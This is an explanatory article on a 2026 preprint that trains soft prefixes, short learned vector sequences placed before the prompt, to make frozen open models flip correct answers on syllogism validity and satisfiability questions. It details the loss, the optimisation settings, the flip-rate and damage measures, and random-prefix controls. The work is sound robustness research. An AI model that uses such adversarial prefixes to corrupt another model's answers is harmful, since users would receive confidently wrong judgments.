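# How learned soft prefixes change a language model's correct answers

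## Soft prefixes and stable answers

A soft prefix is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before a language model's prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. Researchers devised the technique around 2021 as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks, but the same kind of training can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. Chen (2026) did this in the July preprint *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, using syllogisms, the two-premise arguments of traditional logic, on three openly available models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B. The study relies on the fact that a program can compute the right answer to any syllogism exactly. It also relies on the vectors leaving the question's wording unchanged, so the right answer is the same with or without the prefix.

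### From text to answer scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. To process a prompt, it looks up each token's embedding and puts these vectors in order. From then on, the model works only with numbers, as a stack of layers transforms the vectors. In most current models, the calculation at each position uses the positions to its left, so the vector at the end of the prompt depends on everything before it. In the last step, which Li and Liang (2021) write out in *Prefix-Tuning*, a matrix turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

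The model's weights are the billions of numbers that govern all these transformations. A model is frozen when its weights stay fixed while something else, here the prefix, is trained.

When a question allows only two answers, their scores are enough to settle which one the model prefers. The source answer is the correct answer that the model gave at first, and the target answer is the wrong one that the prefix's training aims for. The answer margin for a question x is then

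M(x) = score(target answer | x) − score(source answer | x).

While the margin is negative, the correct answer is still the more probable one, and the answer changes once the margin rises above zero. Suppose a model gives the correct answer "valid" a probability of 90% and "invalid" 9%. The margin is then ln(0.09/0.90), or about −2.3. A prefix that raises it by 3 brings it to +0.7, which makes "invalid" about twice as probable as "valid". A prefix that raises it by only 2 brings it to −0.3, so the answer stays "valid", though a slightly larger increase would have changed it.

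### Prompts made of free vectors

Since the layers operate on vectors, the vectors at the front of the sequence need not come from the vocabulary at all. If E(x₁), …, E(xₙ) are the embeddings of the prompt's n tokens, a soft prefix of length m is a sequence P = [p₁, …, pₘ], and the model receives

[p₁, …, pₘ, E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)].

Each pᵢ has as many entries as an ordinary embedding, but each entry can take any value. A hard prompt, by contrast, consists of real tokens, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

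The entries of a free vector can change by any amount, so backpropagation can compute how a small change in each one would alter the model's output. This isn't possible with hard prompts, which have to be searched for among separate words, because no word is 1% different from "therefore". *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of ways to adapt models by training few parameters, describes soft prompts as turning a discrete search problem into a continuous one.

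Researchers originally developed soft prefixes to avoid needing a full copy of a model for each task. Fine-tuning, which retrains all of a model's weights for a task, works well but produces a new copy each time. Prompting in plain words avoids the copies but used to perform much worse. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) point out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, scored 71.8 on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, while a fine-tuned model one sixteenth its size scored 89.3.

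Prefix-tuning and prompt tuning are closely related methods. In prefix-tuning, Li and Liang place trained vectors before the input at every layer of the network. Later tokens can attend to these vectors as if they were "virtual tokens", and the vectors contain about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. Prefix-tuning performed about as well as fine-tuning at describing data tables in prose, but somewhat worse at summarisation. In prompt tuning, Lester and colleagues train vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute everything that follows. For their largest model, with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 trained numbers.

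Chen calls the vectors in the syllogism study prefixes but trains them only at the input, so the method is prompt tuning. According to Li and Liang, free vectors at the input can do more than real words, which are limited to the stored embeddings, but less than vectors trained at all layers. Chen's prefixes are therefore not the strongest intervention of their type.

Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched fine-tuning at their largest model size, where even a single trained vector gave strong results, but lagged behind on smaller models. Those vectors helped a model do a task well, so the result does not directly show whether soft prefixes can override correct answers. It does indicate that a little added input can shift a large frozen model's behaviour. Lester and colleagues also note that prompt tuning changes only the network's input, whereas adapters, which are small trained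 modules inserted between a model's layers, change the function the network computes. A wrong answer under a soft prefix is therefore one that the unaltered network gives to some input.

That input is hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector and found tight clusters such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the vectors made little sense when read in sequence. Chen considers such nearest-word readings a rough diagnostic at best, and interprets a prefix by looking at which answers it changes and which it doesn't.

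### Accuracy and answer stability

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Answer stability is whether a correct answer stays the same after irrelevant context is added. Chen calls this robustness and measures it only on questions the model answered correctly without a prefix, so consistently repeating a wrong answer does not count as robustness.

Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in stability. For example, models A and B might both answer all four questions on a benchmark correctly, A with margins of −6, −5, −7 and −4, and B with margins of −0.5, −1, −0.8 and −6. If irrelevant context raised every margin by 2, A's margins would become −4, −3, −5 and −2, and all its answers would still be correct. B's would become +1.5, +1, +1.2 and −4, and three of its four answers would be wrong.

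The example assumes that the context moves every margin equally, but real context may not. Stability depends on how far the margins move as well as how wide they are, so a model with wide margins could be unstable if a particular prefix moved them very far, and one with narrow margins could be stable if hardly anything moved them. A model might also keep its answers when a stray sentence precedes the question but lose them when the added vectors were found by searching for input that makes it answer incorrectly.

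### Validity and satisfiability

Measuring stability requires questions whose answers are beyond dispute. Syllogisms work well because they use only four types of sentence, each defined exactly in terms of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) traces the relations among the four types back to Aristotle, including the pairing of each sentence with its negation.

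| Sentence | Meaning | Exact denial |
|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | Every member of X is in Y | Some X are not Y |
| No X are Y | X and Y have no member in common | Some X are Y |
| Some X are Y | X and Y have at least one member in common | No X are Y |
| Some X are not Y | X has at least one member outside Y | All X are Y |

Each item in the syllogism study consists of two premises and a candidate conclusion. Chen asks two kinds of question about these items: whether the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are (validity), and whether the premises and conclusion can all be true together (satisfiability).

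The argument "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P" can be checked with three overlapping circles for R, Q and P, which divide the world into eight regions. The first premise empties the two regions inside R but outside Q, and the second empties the two inside Q but outside P. The only part of R that can still have members is the region where all three circles overlap, which lies inside P. The conclusion is therefore true whenever the premises are, so the argument is valid. The three statements are also satisfiable, because they are all true when the three sets contain the same single object.

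With the same two premises, other conclusions give other combinations of answers.

| Conclusion from "All R are Q" and "All Q are P" | Validity | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| All R are P | valid | satisfiable |
| Some P are R | valid | satisfiable |
| All P are R | invalid | satisfiable |
| Some R are not P | invalid | unsatisfiable |

The two questions have different answers for "All P are R". It can be true alongside the premises, if the three sets coincide, but it doesn't have to be, because P may have members that R lacks.

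The conclusion "Some P are R" depends on a convention. If R had no members, modern logic would count "All R are Q" as true because there would be no exceptions, but "Some P are R" would be false, so the argument would have true premises and a false conclusion. Chen excludes this case by requiring every term to denote a non-empty set, and the prompts for Gemma's validity questions state this requirement. It is commonly called the Aristotelian convention, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the square of opposition, hardly anyone before the nineteenth century banned empty terms. Older logicians instead took "Every S is P" to be false when there is no S. This argument is valid under either reading.

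Each premise can take any of the four sentence types with its two terms in either order, which makes eight possibilities. The resulting 64 pairs of premises, combined with four types of conclusion, give the 256 logical forms (abstract patterns, whatever words fill them) in Chen's benchmark. Only 24 forms are valid and only 24 are unsatisfiable. These counts are equal because a conclusion contradicts the premises exactly when the premises entail its denial, and the denial of each type of conclusion is another of the four types. A respondent who always answered "invalid" would be right on 232 of the 256 forms, or 90.6%.

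### Why two kinds of change are always errors

Chen concentrates on answers that change from valid to invalid or from unsatisfiable to satisfiable, because no extra information could justify either change. Nobody can read a soft prefix, so with other changes, the vectors might be acting on the model like extra information, and the new answer might be a sensible response to it rather than a mistake.

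A valid argument has no counterexample, meaning no situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. A new premise adds a condition that a counterexample must meet, so it can rule out counterexamples but cannot create them. A valid argument therefore remains valid when a premise is added. Logicians call this principle weakening, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives it as a standard structural rule. It holds even if the new premise contradicts the old ones, since no situation then makes all the premises true. The same reasoning applies to satisfiability. If no situation makes three statements true together, none makes those three and a fourth true together.

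An added premise can legitimately change the answer in the opposite directions, from "invalid" to "valid" and from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable". "All R are Q, some Q are P, therefore some R are P" is invalid, because the Qs that are P may be different ones from the Qs that are R. Adding "All Q are P" makes it valid. Its three statements are satisfiable together, but adding "No R are P" makes them unsatisfiable. So if a model moves from "invalid" to "valid" under a prefix, it may have treated the vectors as a helpful premise, and the answer alone can't rule this out. This can't justify a move from "valid" to "invalid", because an added premise never makes a valid argument invalid.

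The argument assumes a logic with weakening, the rule that a valid argument stays valid when premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relevant logics lack this rule because they require premises to play a part in deriving the conclusion. People also break the rule in everyday reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A model trained on ordinary text may well have picked up similar habits, which could help explain a wrong answer. The answer would still be wrong, because Chen's benchmark counts an argument as valid if it has no counterexample, and weakening always holds under that definition.

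A prefix might also act more like an instruction than a premise, such as "answer 'invalid' whatever comes next". The reasoning about premises does not cover this case. Chen's prompts address it with a separate rule that only the statements inside a marked block define the problem and that the model must ignore any text before the instruction.

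## Training a prefix against correct answers

Chen writes each of the 256 logical forms in four wordings, which gives 1,024 syllogisms. The wordings use meaningful words ("All ravens are birds"), doubled words, single letters ("All R are B") and random strings ("All qxj are zmd"). Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, used the same four kinds of wording to ask OpenAI's GPT-5 whether each form was satisfiable. They included doubled words such as "City_Socrates" to make the words' meanings more likely to interfere with the logic. GPT-5 answered between 98% and 100% correctly, depending on the wording. With random strings it got all 256 right but gave a wrong explanation for 25 of them. Near-perfect accuracy on these forms is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, which is one reason to test the answers another way.

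### Dividing the forms

Chen assigns 128 forms to training, 64 to development and 64 to testing. The development forms are for choosing prompts and comparing prefixes, and the test forms are for the final measurements. All four wordings of a form are in the same set, so a test question is never a rewording of a training question. Of the 24 valid forms, 12 are in the training set and six are in each of the other two. The 24 unsatisfiable forms are split the same way.

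A test form can still closely resemble a training form. "All A are B" and "All B are C" together imply both "All A are C" and "Some A are C", which are two separate forms in the benchmark. Chen describes no rule for keeping such pairs on the same side of the split, so a prefix may have been trained on a test form's premises with a different conclusion.

Six targeted forms are also a small sample. If the model initially answers all six correctly, each one accounts for about 17 percentage points of the flip rate. Chen therefore trained more prefixes on four other splits, for Gemma and for the larger Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Qwen3.6). The forms rotate through these splits so that each valid or unsatisfiable form appears in a test set once.

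### Selecting the answers to change

Before training a prefix, Chen runs each model without one and keeps only the questions it answers correctly. The models have to answer straight away, and the Qwen models run with their reasoning mode off. Chen used the development forms to choose a prompt and an answer format for each model, and the models performed on those forms as follows.

| Model | Task | Valid or unsatisfiable items correct | Invalid or satisfiable items correct | All items correct |
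|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Validity | 87.5% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | Satisfiability | 100.0% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Validity | 75.0% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Satisfiability | 91.7% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Validity | 100.0% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Satisfiability | 100.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 90.6%, and only Qwen3.6 does better. Gemma labelled every valid argument valid, but also about a fifth of the invalid ones. Chen drops the questions a model gets wrong, so each model has its own set of questions, and weaker models have smaller sets.

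The next step is to choose a direction, such as from "valid" to "invalid". This splits the remaining questions, called the eligible examples (A), into two groups. The targeted examples (S) are those whose correct answer is the source answer, here "valid". The other class (C) contains the rest, whose correct answer is already the target answer because there are only two answers.

Dong and colleagues give this example of a valid argument: "Some lawyers are presidents, no presidents are scientists, therefore some lawyers are not scientists." It belongs to S, so training pushes the model to call it invalid. If the conclusion is instead "all lawyers are scientists", the argument is invalid and belongs to C, where the model should still answer "invalid". In the satisfiability task, this second set of statements is a targeted example because it is unsatisfiable.

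The target is a meaning, not a particular symbol. In one answer format, the model replies with A or B, and Chen randomises which letter stands for which meaning for each question, so a prefix that only made A more likely would push some answers towards the target and others away from it. The other main format uses 1 for "valid" or "satisfiable" and 0 for the opposite.

### The loss

Training searches for a prefix P that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

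L(P) = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(target answer | P, x) − λ (1/|A|) Σ log p(correct answer | P, x)

The first sum is over the targeted training examples and the second is over all eligible training examples, where |S| and |A| are the sizes of these groups. The term −log p penalises the model for giving the answer a low probability. It is zero at a probability of 1, about 0.1 at 0.9, and 2.3 at 0.1.

The first part, the target term, falls as the model becomes more likely to give the wrong answer to the targeted examples. The second part, the preservation term, falls as the model becomes more likely to give the correct answer. The preservation term has weight λ, which is 1 in the main experiments.

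The preservation term affects the two groups differently, although it appears to protect every answer the model got right. It rewards the source answer on targeted examples, which works against the target term, but rewards the target answer on examples from the other class, where that answer is correct. If all 128 training forms are eligible, 12 are targeted and 116 belong to the other class. The target term then has a total weight of 1 towards the target answer. The preservation term adds 116/128, or 0.91, in the same direction and 12/128, or 0.09, against it. About 95% of the loss's total weight therefore favours the target answer.

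Chen also trained prefixes with a simpler objective that pushes every eligible example towards the target answer and has no preservation term. In the main directions, this objective differs from the full loss mostly by omitting that term, which has a small weight and opposes the push towards the target.

### Optimising the vectors

Each prefix has 8 or 16 vectors, and training changes only these vectors. Their entries start as random numbers close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training takes 100 steps with a batch size of 1, so each update uses very few questions. At every step, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry, and an optimiser uses these gradients to adjust the entries.

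The optimiser is AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.01. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent history of its gradients. According to the original paper, *Adam* (2014), the learning rate roughly limits how far a parameter can move in one step. The vectors can still end up far from where they started. Over 100 steps, an entry could move by about 1, which is fifty times the initial spread, if its gradient kept pointing the same way.

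AdamW differs from Adam in separating weight decay, a steady shrinking of the parameters towards zero, from the step that reduces the loss (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*). The difference hardly matters here, because Chen's settings shrink each parameter by one part in 10,000 per step, or about 1% over a whole run. Chen also caps the overall size of the gradient, which limits the influence of any one unusual question.

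These runs are very short by the standards of ordinary prompt tuning. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate of 0.3 and usually 100 vectors. Counting repeats, that is 960,000 examples, thousands of times as many as in one of Chen's runs. But Lester and colleagues wanted the best possible performance on a range of language tasks, whereas Chen's prefixes only have to change which of two answers the model prefers.

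Chen's prefix started from random vectors, so any tendency towards "invalid" has to come from the training. If Chen had started from the embedding of "invalid", the trained prefix might have worked simply by keeping that word in front of the question. Lester and colleagues found that their smaller models did better when the vectors started as the embeddings of the possible answers, and that these answer words usually remained recognisable after training.

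Chen trains each prefix on one wording. Four wordings, two lengths and four random seeds give 32 prefixes for every combination of model, task and answer format, or 384 in all. Most results average over all the prefixes in a condition and come from continuation scoring, which compares the likelihoods the model assigns to the allowed answers. When the models write out their answers, Chen uses only prefixes that did well on the development forms, judged mainly by flip rate minus damage.

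### Flip rate, damage and the constant answer

Chen measures a prefix's effect on the eligible examples in three ways.

Flip rate = (examples in S that now get the target answer) / |S|

Damage = (examples in C that now get a wrong answer) / |C|

Target-answer rate = (examples in S and C that now get the target answer) / (|S| + |C|)

Some of Chen's tables instead compute the target-answer rate over every evaluated example, including those the model got wrong at first. The test set for each task contains 24 targeted examples (six forms in four wordings) and 232 others. If a model answered all of them correctly without a prefix, a few hypothetical outcomes in the direction from "valid" to "invalid" would score like this:

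| Answers under the prefix | Flip rate | Damage | Target-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer changes | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Half of the valid arguments become "invalid" | 50% | 0% | 95.3% |
| "Invalid" to every question | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The opposite answer to every question | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |

A model that answers "invalid" to every question gets the best possible score, a flip rate of 100% with no damage, and would rank first under Chen's rule for selecting prefixes. A prefix could produce these answers by making the model stop distinguishing between arguments, or by making it mislabel only the valid ones while still recognising them. The model's answers on this benchmark cannot show which happened.

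Chen points out this ambiguity and treats a high flip rate with low damage as a sign that a prefix is strong, but does not infer that it targets any logical structure. The ambiguity comes from choosing the two directions in which every change must be an error, because both go from the rare answer to the common one.

The target-answer rate can't resolve the matter, because it follows from the other two measures and the sizes of the groups:

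Target-answer rate = (|S| × flip rate + |C| × (1 − damage)) / (|S| + |C|)

In the table, the rate is also already 90.6% before any answer changes, so 98% corresponds to 19 flips out of 24 if there is no damage. A reader who assumed the rate started at zero would greatly overestimate the prefix's effect.

Ordinary accuracy would be even more misleading. Gemma correctly answered 80.9% of the development questions on validity, and its mistakes were all invalid arguments that it called valid. A prefix that made it always answer "invalid" would overturn all its correct "valid" answers but raise its accuracy to 90.6%. Chen's measures leave out the questions that Gemma got wrong at first, so corrected mistakes can't offset new ones.

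The safeguard is weak because there are only two possible answers. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a similar loss on image classifiers, which choose among many classes. They trained a single pattern of small pixel changes to make a classifier mistake one class for another, such as a right-turn sign for a left-turn sign, while still recognising everything else. Without a safeguard, the pattern also pushed many other images into the chosen wrong class, so they added a term that rewards keeping the original prediction on the untargeted classes.

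In that setting, a constant answer is easy to detect. One of their datasets has 43 classes of traffic sign, so a pattern that made a network label every sign "turn left" would cause errors in 41 classes besides the targeted one. Some spillover remained even with the safeguard. For two of the networks that Benz and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the patterns moved about 73% of the targeted images and 14% to 17% of the others into the wrong class on average. Such spillover can't appear in a benchmark with two answers, because there is no third class.

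### The best target probability for one example

The preservation term opposes the target term on targeted examples, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability below 1. Chen's paper does not derive this probability, but a short calculation from the loss gives it.

Take one targeted example and let q be the probability of the target answer. With two answers, the source answer has probability 1 − q. The example contributes to both terms of the loss:

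−(1/|S|) log q − (λ/|A|) log(1 − q)

The first part falls as q rises and the second part grows. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

1/(|S| q) = λ / (|A| (1 − q)),

and solving for q gives the best target probability:

q* = |A| / (|A| + λ|S|)

In the main directions, the target answer has a weight of 1/12 for each targeted example and the source answer has a weight of 1/128, so the weighting strongly favors the target. In the reverse directions, from "invalid" to "valid" or from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable", there are 116 targeted examples, so the weights are almost equal at 1/116 and 1/128.

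| Direction | Eligible examples | Targeted examples | λ | Best target probability | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare to common answer | 128 | 12 | 1 | 0.91 | +2.37 |
| Common to rare answer | 128 | 116 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.10 |
| Common to rare answer | 128 | 116 | 2 | 0.36 | −0.59 |

The last column converts the probability into an answer margin, which must be above zero for the answer to change. In the main directions, a prefix that minimises the loss gives a margin well above zero. In reverse with λ = 1, the margin is barely above zero, so a slightly weaker effect on a new question would leave the correct answer in place. With λ = 2, the loss is lowest when the targeted answers do not change. Chen tried this weight in one reverse direction, from "invalid" to "valid" on Gemma.

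The calculation assumes that the model answers every training form correctly at first, but this assumption makes little difference to the result. If Gemma's accuracy on the training forms matched its accuracy on the development forms for validity, the three probabilities would be 0.90, 0.53 and 0.36.

It also assumes the prefix can set each example's probability separately, although one prefix has to serve all the examples. At the other extreme, a prefix might produce the same target probability on every question, in both classes. The loss would then be lowest at 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40, and the conclusions about which answers change would be the same.

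A third assumption is that training continues until the loss stops falling. With 100 steps, training may well end before then, and a prefix could be on either side of the best value for a given question.

How training samples its examples matters more. Chen's settings list separate pools for targeted and other-class examples, but not the proportions. The calculation holds if the preservation term samples the two classes in proportion to their size, as the written loss implies. If it sampled them equally often, the best probability for λ = 1 would be 0.67 in both directions and the asymmetry would disappear. Chen notes that most of the preservation examples in the reverse runs have the common answer, which suggests proportional sampling. The code, which Chen plans to release after peer review, should show which method was used.

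If the sampling is proportional, the loss favours fewer changes in the reverse directions, where Chen measured lower flip rates. Those lower rates therefore can't be taken as a direct measure of how resistant the models' "invalid" and "satisfiable" answers are to change.

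## How many correct answers change

Chen's prefixes changed between 40% and 94% of the targeted answers on logical forms kept out of training. Both Qwen models lost most of their correct answers in every condition. Gemma lost more than half in one direction and about 40% in the other.

### Results on unseen forms

Chen tests the prefixes under three conditions. With matched wording, the test questions use the same style of words as the prefix's training questions. With new wording, they use a different style, such as random strings for a prefix trained on meaningful words. With a rephrased prompt, the instructions around the syllogism change as well. The table uses continuation scoring, and each cell lists the flip rate followed by the damage.

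| Model | Direction | Matched wording | New wording | Rephrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 85.4% / 0.5% | 90.3% / 1.8% | 75.8% / 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | Valid to invalid | 89.6% / 0.0% | 73.6% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 93.8% / 7.6% | 71.5% / 12.7% | 71.6% / 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 81.2% / 17.0% | 52.5% / 16.0% | 56.8% / 18.0% |
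| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 40.9% / 1.2% | 39.6% / 1.4% | 42.4% / 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 60.9% / 0.2% | 56.2% / 0.3% | 54.4% / 0.7% |

Qwen3.6 shows the cleanest pattern, with flip rates from 72% to 90% and almost no damage. It was also the most accurate of the three models before any prefix was added, so high accuracy did not protect its answers from flipping here.

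The columns are not quite comparable. In every row except the last, the matched figure covers eight prefixes and one style of wording (meaningful words for satisfiability, doubled words for validity). The new-wording figure covers only random strings, with the 24 prefixes trained on the other styles, and the rephrased figure covers all four styles and 32 prefixes. Qwen3.6's drop from 89.6% to 73.6% on validity therefore exaggerates the effect of changing the wording. Its matched flip rate averaged over all four styles is 75.2%, so the doubled words were an easy case. In the last row, which uses all 32 prefixes throughout, Gemma's rate falls by less than seven points between the first column and the third.

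The learned prefixes damage a much larger share of Qwen3-8B's answers than of the other models', up to 18% on validity. Here, damage means that the model starts to call invalid arguments valid, the opposite of what the prefix was trained to produce. Chen's target-answer rate for rephrased prompts implies that valid arguments make up only about a tenth of Qwen3-8B's eligible questions, so 18% damage produces roughly three times as many new errors as the 56.8% flip rate. Random vectors of the same size damaged at most 2.3% of its validity answers, so general fragility in the smaller model doesn't explain the damage.

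### Random prefixes

Chen uses matched random prefixes to check whether any strange vectors at the front of a prompt, even untrained ones, could confuse a model. Each random prefix contains as many vectors as a learned prefix and has the same norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. If size and unfamiliarity were enough to change answers, the random prefixes would work about as well as the learned ones.

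Random prefixes have little effect. With matched wording, they changed at most 2.1% of Qwen3.6's targeted answers and none of Qwen3-8B's. Up to 9.6% of Gemma's satisfiability answers changed. The strictest comparison is on Gemma's validity questions, where Chen pairs each learned prefix with its own random prefix and tests both on the same questions. Under new wordings, the random prefixes flipped 0.5% of the targeted answers, while the learned ones flipped 56.2%. Under rephrased prompts, the rates were 0.3% and 54.4%.

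The random vectors still changed some of Gemma's answers, mostly away from the target. Gemma switched from "invalid" to "valid" on 4.3% of the invalid arguments under new wordings and 9.7% under rephrased prompts, more than it did with the learned prefixes.

Random vectors can have a much larger effect when a model writes out its work. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers in South Korea drew random vectors with the same mean and variance as a model's embedding table and added them to mathematics prompts. Placed at the front, they lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 85.8% to 76.3%. A small Qwen mathematics model, running with a chat format it had not been trained on, improved from 37.5% to 66.1% on the same problems. According to the paper, the unfamiliar vectors flatten the probabilities of the first few words, which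 leads the model to write a different solution. Chen's continuation scoring only compares two fixed answers, so the model can't diverge in this way, which may be why random prefixes have so little effect there. The vectors in the two studies also differ in size, so Chen's low rates don't show that random prefixes are harmless in general.

A single random prefix is a weak baseline, though, because training searches for a good prefix. Chen therefore drew 1,000 random prefixes for each of the two directions on Qwen3.6, ranked them by flip rate minus damage on the development forms, and tested the best 20.

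| Direction | Best flip rate on development forms | Mean of the 20 on test forms | Highest of the 20 on test forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 25.0% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Valid to invalid | 50.0% | 13.9% | 30.4% |

Much of the apparent success on the development forms was luck, because with 1,000 candidates and only 24 targeted questions in each development set, some prefixes were bound to do well by chance. The validity result is still well above what a single random prefix achieved, so a few random prefixes do push Qwen3.6 towards "invalid" on unseen forms. But even the best of them reached less than half the average rate of the learned prefixes.

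However, 1,000 random draws sample almost none of the possible prefixes, because a prefix of eight vectors has many thousands of entries. The control shows that effective prefixes are rare among random ones of the same size, though training finds them in 100 steps.

### Four other splits

All the learned-prefix rates above come from the original split of the forms. To see how much the rates depend on that split, Chen trained eight prefixes on each of the four other splits for Gemma and Qwen3.6, and paired each prefix with a random one. The table gives the learned-prefix flip rate first and the random-prefix rate second. The last row is the plain average of the four splits.

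| Split | Qwen3.6, unsatisfiable to satisfiable | Qwen3.6, valid to invalid | Gemma, unsatisfiable to satisfiable | Gemma, valid to invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84.9% / 3.6% | 56.4% / 1.4% | 42.7% / 5.6% | 90.6% / 4.2% |
| Second | 92.2% / 1.0% | 87.2% / 0.5% | 58.5% / 3.3% | 97.9% / 0.5% |
| Third | 87.5% / 2.1% | 79.2% / 1.6% | 42.9% / 3.6% | 99.0% / 0.0% |
| Fourth | 70.1% / 7.6% | 93.6% / 24.0% | 50.2% / 2.6% | 92.7% / 0.0% |
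| Average | 83.7% / 3.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 48.6% / 3.8% | 95.1% / 1.2% |

The learned prefixes did better than untrained vectors in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points. The comparisons are not independent, since they involve only two models and the splits share training forms. But even the smallest gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Random prefixes had an unusually high flip rate in the fourth validity split, where they flipped 24% of Qwen3.6's targeted answers. The learned prefixes also had their highest rate there. Qwen3.6 may have only narrowly favored its correct answers on some of those forms, so that even a random prefix could change them. Damage was also not as consistently low as on the original split, reaching 11.4% in one of Qwen3.6's satisfiability runs.

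The averages in the last row are better estimates than the rates from the original split, because they cover all 24 targeted forms for each task. For Qwen3.6, the averages and the original rates are fairly close. Its matched rates on the original split, averaged over all four styles of wording, were 84.9% for satisfiability and 75.2% for validity.

For validity, Gemma's flip rate was 60.9% on the original split with matched wording and at least 90.6% on each of the others. Prefixes trained on the new splits flipped every targeted answer on the original six test forms, so Chen rules out the explanation that those forms happened to be hard to change.

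The difference must therefore come from the prefixes and how they were trained. Chen attributes it to the complete split, including the choice of training and development forms. The development forms can't have affected these rates directly, because the rates average over all trained prefixes rather than a selection. The most likely cause is therefore the 12 targeted training forms. Training on some sets of valid arguments may produce a push that carries over better to other valid arguments. The training wording may also have contributed. The original split had a separate set of prefixes for each style of wording, but each new split has only eight prefixes, one for each combination of two lengths and four random seeds.

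This discrepancy also affects how the models rank. On validity, Gemma looks more stable than Qwen3.6 on the original split but less stable on average across the other four. The order is consistent only for satisfiability, where Gemma's flip rate is lower on every split. The models also answered in different formats, so even that difference may be partly due to the prompt.

### Individual prefixes and written answers

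Averages don't show how much individual prefixes differ. Chen reports the spread for 32 Qwen3.6 prefixes in each direction, all trained with the same loss and tested on their own style of wording. Each prefix is tested on at most six targeted questions, so a single question can change its flip rate a lot.

| Direction | Mean | Median | Middle half of prefixes | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 84.9% | 100% | 83.3% to 100% | 16.7% to 100% |
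| Valid to invalid | 75.2% | 83.3% | 50.0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

At least half of the satisfiability prefixes changed every targeted answer. At least a quarter of the validity prefixes did too, but at least one changed none. These prefixes differ only in length, training wording and random seed, so someone who trained just one and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model's answers were stable.

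Continuation scoring also differs from ordinary use, in which the model writes a reply. So Chen had the models write their answers under prefixes selected on the development forms. The models always took the most likely next token and stopped after at most 32 tokens.

| Model | Direction and answer format | Flip rate | Damage | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable, A/B | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
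| Qwen3.6 | Valid to invalid, A/B | 97.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | Valid to invalid, 1/0 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable, A/B | 66.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid, A/B | 80.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable, A/B | 92.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable, 1/0 | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates show what a well-chosen prefix can do, but they are weak evidence about a typical one. Gemma's 92.9% is more than twice its average of about 40% under continuation scoring, but selection alone could account for the increase. The answer counts are also misleading. Qwen3.6's 97.2% is 140 of 144 answers, but most of the 144 are repeats because the test set has only 24 targeted questions per task.

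Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its selected satisfiability prefixes flipped 66.7% of written answers, a smaller share than its prefixes flipped on average under continuation scoring in each of the three conditions. Writing the answer seems to weaken the effect in this model, although the comparison is less exact because the program couldn't read a few replies.

The table leaves out Gemma's validity questions because the program that reads the answers failed on 71.9% to 78.9% of Gemma's replies, even without a prefix. Chen does not report a flip rate for the rest, which make up only about a quarter of the questions and are not representative. Chen left out Qwen3-8B's validity answers in the 1/0 format for the same reason. As a result, there is no flip rate in written answers to compare with the strongest result in the repeated splits, Gemma's change from "valid" to "invalid".

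### How precise the rates are

The main uncertainty comes from the six targeted forms in each test set. To estimate it, Chen uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples both the forms and the prefixes with replacement and recalculates the flip rate each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

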